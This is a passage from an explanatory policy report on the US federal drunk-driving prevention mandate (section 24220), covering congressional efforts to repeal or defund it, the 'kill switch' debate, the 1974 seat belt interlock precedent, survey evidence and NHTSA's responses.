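Roy's amendment was a single sentence repealing section 24220 (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-27*, 2026). Massie's amendments would have left the section in law but barred NHTSA from spending that year's money on it, so the agency would have had a legal duty that it could not lawfully pay anyone to carry out.

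A funding ban expires with the funding law, but Congress can renew it every year, as it has done with the ban on requiring driver-facing cameras in apprentices' trucks. A funding ban is also easier to enact than a repeal because members can attach it to a bill that has to pass.

Massie's amendments lost by 28 votes in 2023 and by 104 in 2026. The House Democratic Whip's *H.R. 7148* (2026) summarises the 2026 amendment as also covering any requirements that would support "kill switch" technology. According to Keith Self, a Texas Republican who supported it, 57 Republicans and 211 Democrats voted against it. The amendment was to a large funding package that the House passed 341 to 88 the same day. Some members may have voted against any change that could delay the package, so the larger defeat doesn't necessarily mean that the mandate had become more popular. An unrelated amendment to remove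 money for some local projects lost by even more.

The June amendment got further. The House Appropriations Committee adopted it and then approved the whole bill by 34 votes to 27, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill Blocking Drunk Driving ‘Kill Switch’* (2026). MADD (2026) objected that the amendment would turn a required safety rule into "the possibility of a study", because the Secretary of Transportation "may study" the technology but would not have to. Most opposition to the rule comes from Republicans, but Gluesenkamp Perez, who also opposes it, is a Democrat.

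The House Appropriations Committee's *H.R. 9170* (2026), as the committee sent it to the full House, includes $202 million for NHTSA's work under federal vehicle safety law. The amendment is meant to keep the agency from spending that money on the rule.

### Where matters stood in December 2026

The 2027 transportation funding bill had not become law, and a stopgap funded the government until 11 December. Stopgaps normally continue the previous year's terms. Those terms did not include Massie's ban, because his January amendment had failed, so NHTSA could keep working on the rule.

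On 8 December House appropriators proposed another stopgap, lasting until 19 March 2027. Their plan, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026), would add full-year funding bills only for Congress, military construction and veterans' programmes, leaving the transportation bill for later. According to Rosenberg's *Johnson Pushes Narrow Funding Plan as Thune Races to Finalize Megabill* (2026), Senate leaders wanted a larger package, and the two chambers had not agreed with three days left. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) had drafted its own transportation bill in November, so the June ban would have to survive negotiations between the chambers.

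The highway bill was also stuck. The BUILD America 250 Act would renew federal road, rail and transit programmes for 2027 to 2031. The National Association of Counties (NACo, 2026) puts the cost at $580 billion. A House committee approved its part of the bill in May, but the full House never voted on it, according to a post by Davis (2026) for a campaign group that wants Congress to abandon the bill. Congress had only extended the existing programmes to 11 December (Obando, 2026).

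Section 24220 came from the same infrastructure law as those programmes, but its order to NHTSA has no expiry date. The highway bill matters because it is an obvious place for Congress to amend or repeal the section.

Democrats will control the House from January 2027. Perry's bill and the unfinished funding and highway bills will then die unless someone reintroduces them. A repeal looks unlikely to pass the next House, since 211 Democrats voted to keep the funding in January 2026, but a funding ban could still return as part of a deal with the Senate. Congress has not passed any attempt to stop the rule, so for now no car is required to have the technology mainly because of NHTSA's delay.

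### What "kill switch" could mean

People use "kill switch" for at least three different things, and the answer to whether section 24220 requires one depends on which they mean.

The most alarming version of the claim is that **the government could control a car from outside it**. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, compared a switch "that can be controlled by the government" to Orwell's *1984*, and Self claimed that officials would be able to turn off anyone's car at will. Kelley Blue Book's *Explaining the Car ‘Kill Switch’ Controversy*, which quotes both, found no such requirement in the law. The text supports that reading, since it doesn't mention a radio link, an outside operator or any official's power to send a command.

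Under every alternative in the law's definition, **the car itself must be able to prevent or limit driving** when it detects impairment. Kelley Blue Book accepts that this is arguably a kill switch, and supporters weaken their case when they dismiss the phrase altogether. A sober driver would be just as stranded if the car misread them and locked its transmission as if an official had switched it off.

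The statute's text cannot settle the prediction that the car's own lockout will later become one that officials can control remotely. That change would require connecting the lockout to a network, building a way to send it commands, and giving officials legal authority to use it. Section 24220 requires none of these steps. However, many new cars already have a network connection, and the mandate would put a lockout in every new car, which would make the remaining steps easier.

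Companies can already control some cars remotely without the mandate. General Motors has offered a service since 2009 that can slow a stolen car once the police have found it, and some lenders fit devices that stop a borrower's car from starting after missed payments. These examples make the prediction more plausible, because they suggest companies will build such tools when they have a use for them. But stopping section 24220 would not prevent remote control, and a law aimed at remote commands would address it more directly.

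MADD lists things that the law "does not authorize", including remote shutdown, GPS tracking, and collecting or selling driver data. The list is accurate, but a lack of authorisation restricts the government more than companies. Officials generally need legal authority to take control of someone's car, whereas a manufacturer needs no federal authorisation to collect data. The section does not forbid outside connections or data sharing either.

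MADD also told Kelley Blue Book that the technology's "sole purpose" is to stop people from driving while illegally impaired. NHTSA's reading is broader and includes drowsy and distracted drivers, who may not be breaking any law.

Congress could settle much of this dispute with a short amendment requiring the system to work entirely inside the car and ignore outside commands. Supporters would lose nothing they say they want, and MADD has offered to work with any member of Congress on privacy. Opponents who object only to government control would get a binding ban on it, but those who object to the automatic lockout would still want a repeal.

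### The best case for each side

The strongest argument against the mandate is that Congress ordered every new car to assess its driver on every trip and act on the result, without setting an error rate, a right of appeal or any limit on the data. This argument does not depend on remote control. Massie has asked how a driver could appeal against a decision that a car makes at the roadside. Roy told McKinnon that the mandate allows "round-the-clock monitoring of Americans in their own cars" and threatens Fourth Amendment rights. The constitutional claim is weak while readings stay in the car, but the section does not guarantee that they will.

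Perry's objections include cost as well as privacy, according to McGreevy (2026) in *Joe Biden mandated all new vehicles come installed with a 'kill switch.'* The rule's cost is not yet known because NHTSA has not chosen a technology. The agency would have to estimate it when proposing a rule.

Civil-liberties advocates worry more narrowly about what companies and police could do with the sensors once every car has them. Kelley Blue Book reports that some privacy advocates fear a shutdown system could eventually allow remote control. These concerns are a better reason to write limits into the rule than to abandon it, since most of the danger comes from data leaving the car.

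Supporters of the mandate point to the nearly 12,000 people who die each year in crashes with a drunk driver. Existing remedies have stopped reducing that number, and the strongest, the ignition interlock, reaches only people the police have already caught. Based on IIHS estimates, which assume that the technology works on every drunk driver, starting a year later would mean about 4,400 fewer lives saved over the following 12 years.

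That figure counts against NHTSA only if a working system is available. A rule that carmakers could not meet would save nobody.

The supporters' best argument is that blocking the work now would give drivers no immediate protection and would stop NHTSA from writing the limits on data, errors and overrides that many critics want. Section 24220 imposes nothing on drivers until NHTSA issues a final rule, and the agency cannot lawfully issue one that is impracticable. NHTSA would first publish a proposal for public comment. Congress could also overturn the final rule by a simple majority in both chambers, though the president could veto that.

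Opponents can reply that a programme is easier to stop before an industry has spent money on it, and they are probably right about that. Suppliers would lobby to keep a market that the law had created, and a president who favoured the rule could veto a resolution against it.

Consumer Reports supports the technology but shares some of its critics' fears. Justin Brookman, its director of privacy and technology policy, wants the sensors to collect only what the system needs and to work locally, without sending anything to the manufacturer or to data brokers. He worries that people who do not trust the systems will avoid cars that have them or "try to defeat them". If he is right, weak privacy protections could reduce the number of lives the technology saves.

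In their comments to NHTSA, carmakers accept the mandate's goal and have not joined the campaign for repeal, but they want the rule to allow for errors. Industry experts told the agency that no technology had proved reliable enough to support a requirement, especially one that restricts driving.

### The seat belt interlock of 1974

An earlier federal rule led to cars that would not start, and it lasted little more than a year. In the early 1970s, NHTSA wanted airbags or other automatic protection in every car. Carmakers objected, and Ford's leaders took their case to President Nixon. The agency then let manufacturers install a cheaper device, the seat belt interlock, in cars built from August 1973, and almost all of them did.

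Sensors in the front seats detected weight, and the starter worked only if everyone in front had fastened a belt after sitting down. A heavy bag of shopping on the passenger seat could stop the car from starting. Many owners disconnected the device or had a mechanic do it.

The interlock still raised belt use. In a roadside count published in 1975, Leon Robertson of the insurers' institute found that about 59 percent of drivers in interlock cars wore a belt, against 28 percent in cars with only a buzzer and a light. In October 1974 Congress barred NHTSA from requiring interlocks. In 2012 it let manufacturers use them voluntarily to meet a standard, but the agency still cannot require them. The ban covers only seat-belt interlocks, so it does not affect section 24220.

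The mandate differs from the interlock in two ways that weaken the comparison as an argument against the mandate. Most drivers in 1973 did not wear belts, so the interlock interfered with most drivers' habits, whereas an accurate alcohol detector would interfere with about one trip in 1,800 and other drivers would hardly notice it. The interlock also mainly protected the people it annoyed, while more than a quarter of the people killed in drunk-driving crashes are neither the drunk driver nor that driver's passengers.

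An alcohol detector's false alarms would be harder to deal with than the seat belt interlock, which drivers could satisfy in a few seconds by buckling up or moving their shopping off the seat. A sober driver whom the detector misread could only wait, retest or find another way to travel. At the 99.9 percent accuracy in NHTSA's example, this would happen to a typical driver about once a year. Congress turned against the interlock after about 14 months even though it had doubled belt use, so it might also turn against a detector that is shown to save lives.

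### What surveys show

Surveys have found majority support for the idea. In 2009 IIHS researchers telephoned about 1,000 US drivers. Some 64 percent thought advanced technology to prevent drunk driving was a good idea if it was reliable, but only 42 percent wanted it in their own car, even at a reasonable price. The gap suggests that many people were thinking of other drivers when they approved.

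Researchers at Johns Hopkins University later surveyed a national sample of adults about the 2021 law, and nearly two thirds supported the requirement for new cars. The results, published in *JAMA Network Open* in 2023, are better evidence about the mandate itself and are hard to reconcile with the claim that the public plainly opposes it.

Wording probably matters a great deal, though. Asking about technology that stops drunk drivers invites people to picture a drunk driver, while asking about a "kill switch" invites them to picture themselves stranded. Neither survey result shows how people would answer if they knew the car might wrongly refuse to move once a year, or once in ten years. NHTSA needs that answer because public acceptance is part of the legal test for a standard.

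The 18,000 comments on the advance notice are useful for their arguments but do not measure public opinion. People choose whether to comment, campaigns supply text for them to copy, and about five in six of the comments were not unique.

### What NHTSA has answered

NHTSA has responded most fully to the worry that these systems will wrongly restrict sober drivers. In its February 2026 report, it promised requirements that "minimize false positive detections and driving restrictions for sober drivers". In its 2024 notice, it called privacy considerations "critical to the design of any system" and asked for advice, but it has not committed to a rule on data.

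The report does not mention a "kill switch" or remote control, so the explanation has been left to MADD, Consumer Reports and the motoring press, although a statement from NHTSA would carry more weight. The agency has not said whether it would allow a detector to connect to a network or accept an outside command, whether drivers would have an emergency override, or how a wrongly blocked owner could get the car repaired.

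Its current research also doesn't indicate which response it prefers. The report describes only one project on responses, which is about a "telltale", a dashboard symbol for alcohol impairment. A telltale alone would not satisfy the statute.

NHTSA has a good reason for not choosing an accuracy figure yet, since no sensor comes close to what it wants. It has less excuse for not addressing remote commands, because it could propose to ban them without knowing whether the eventual detector will use breath, touch or a camera.
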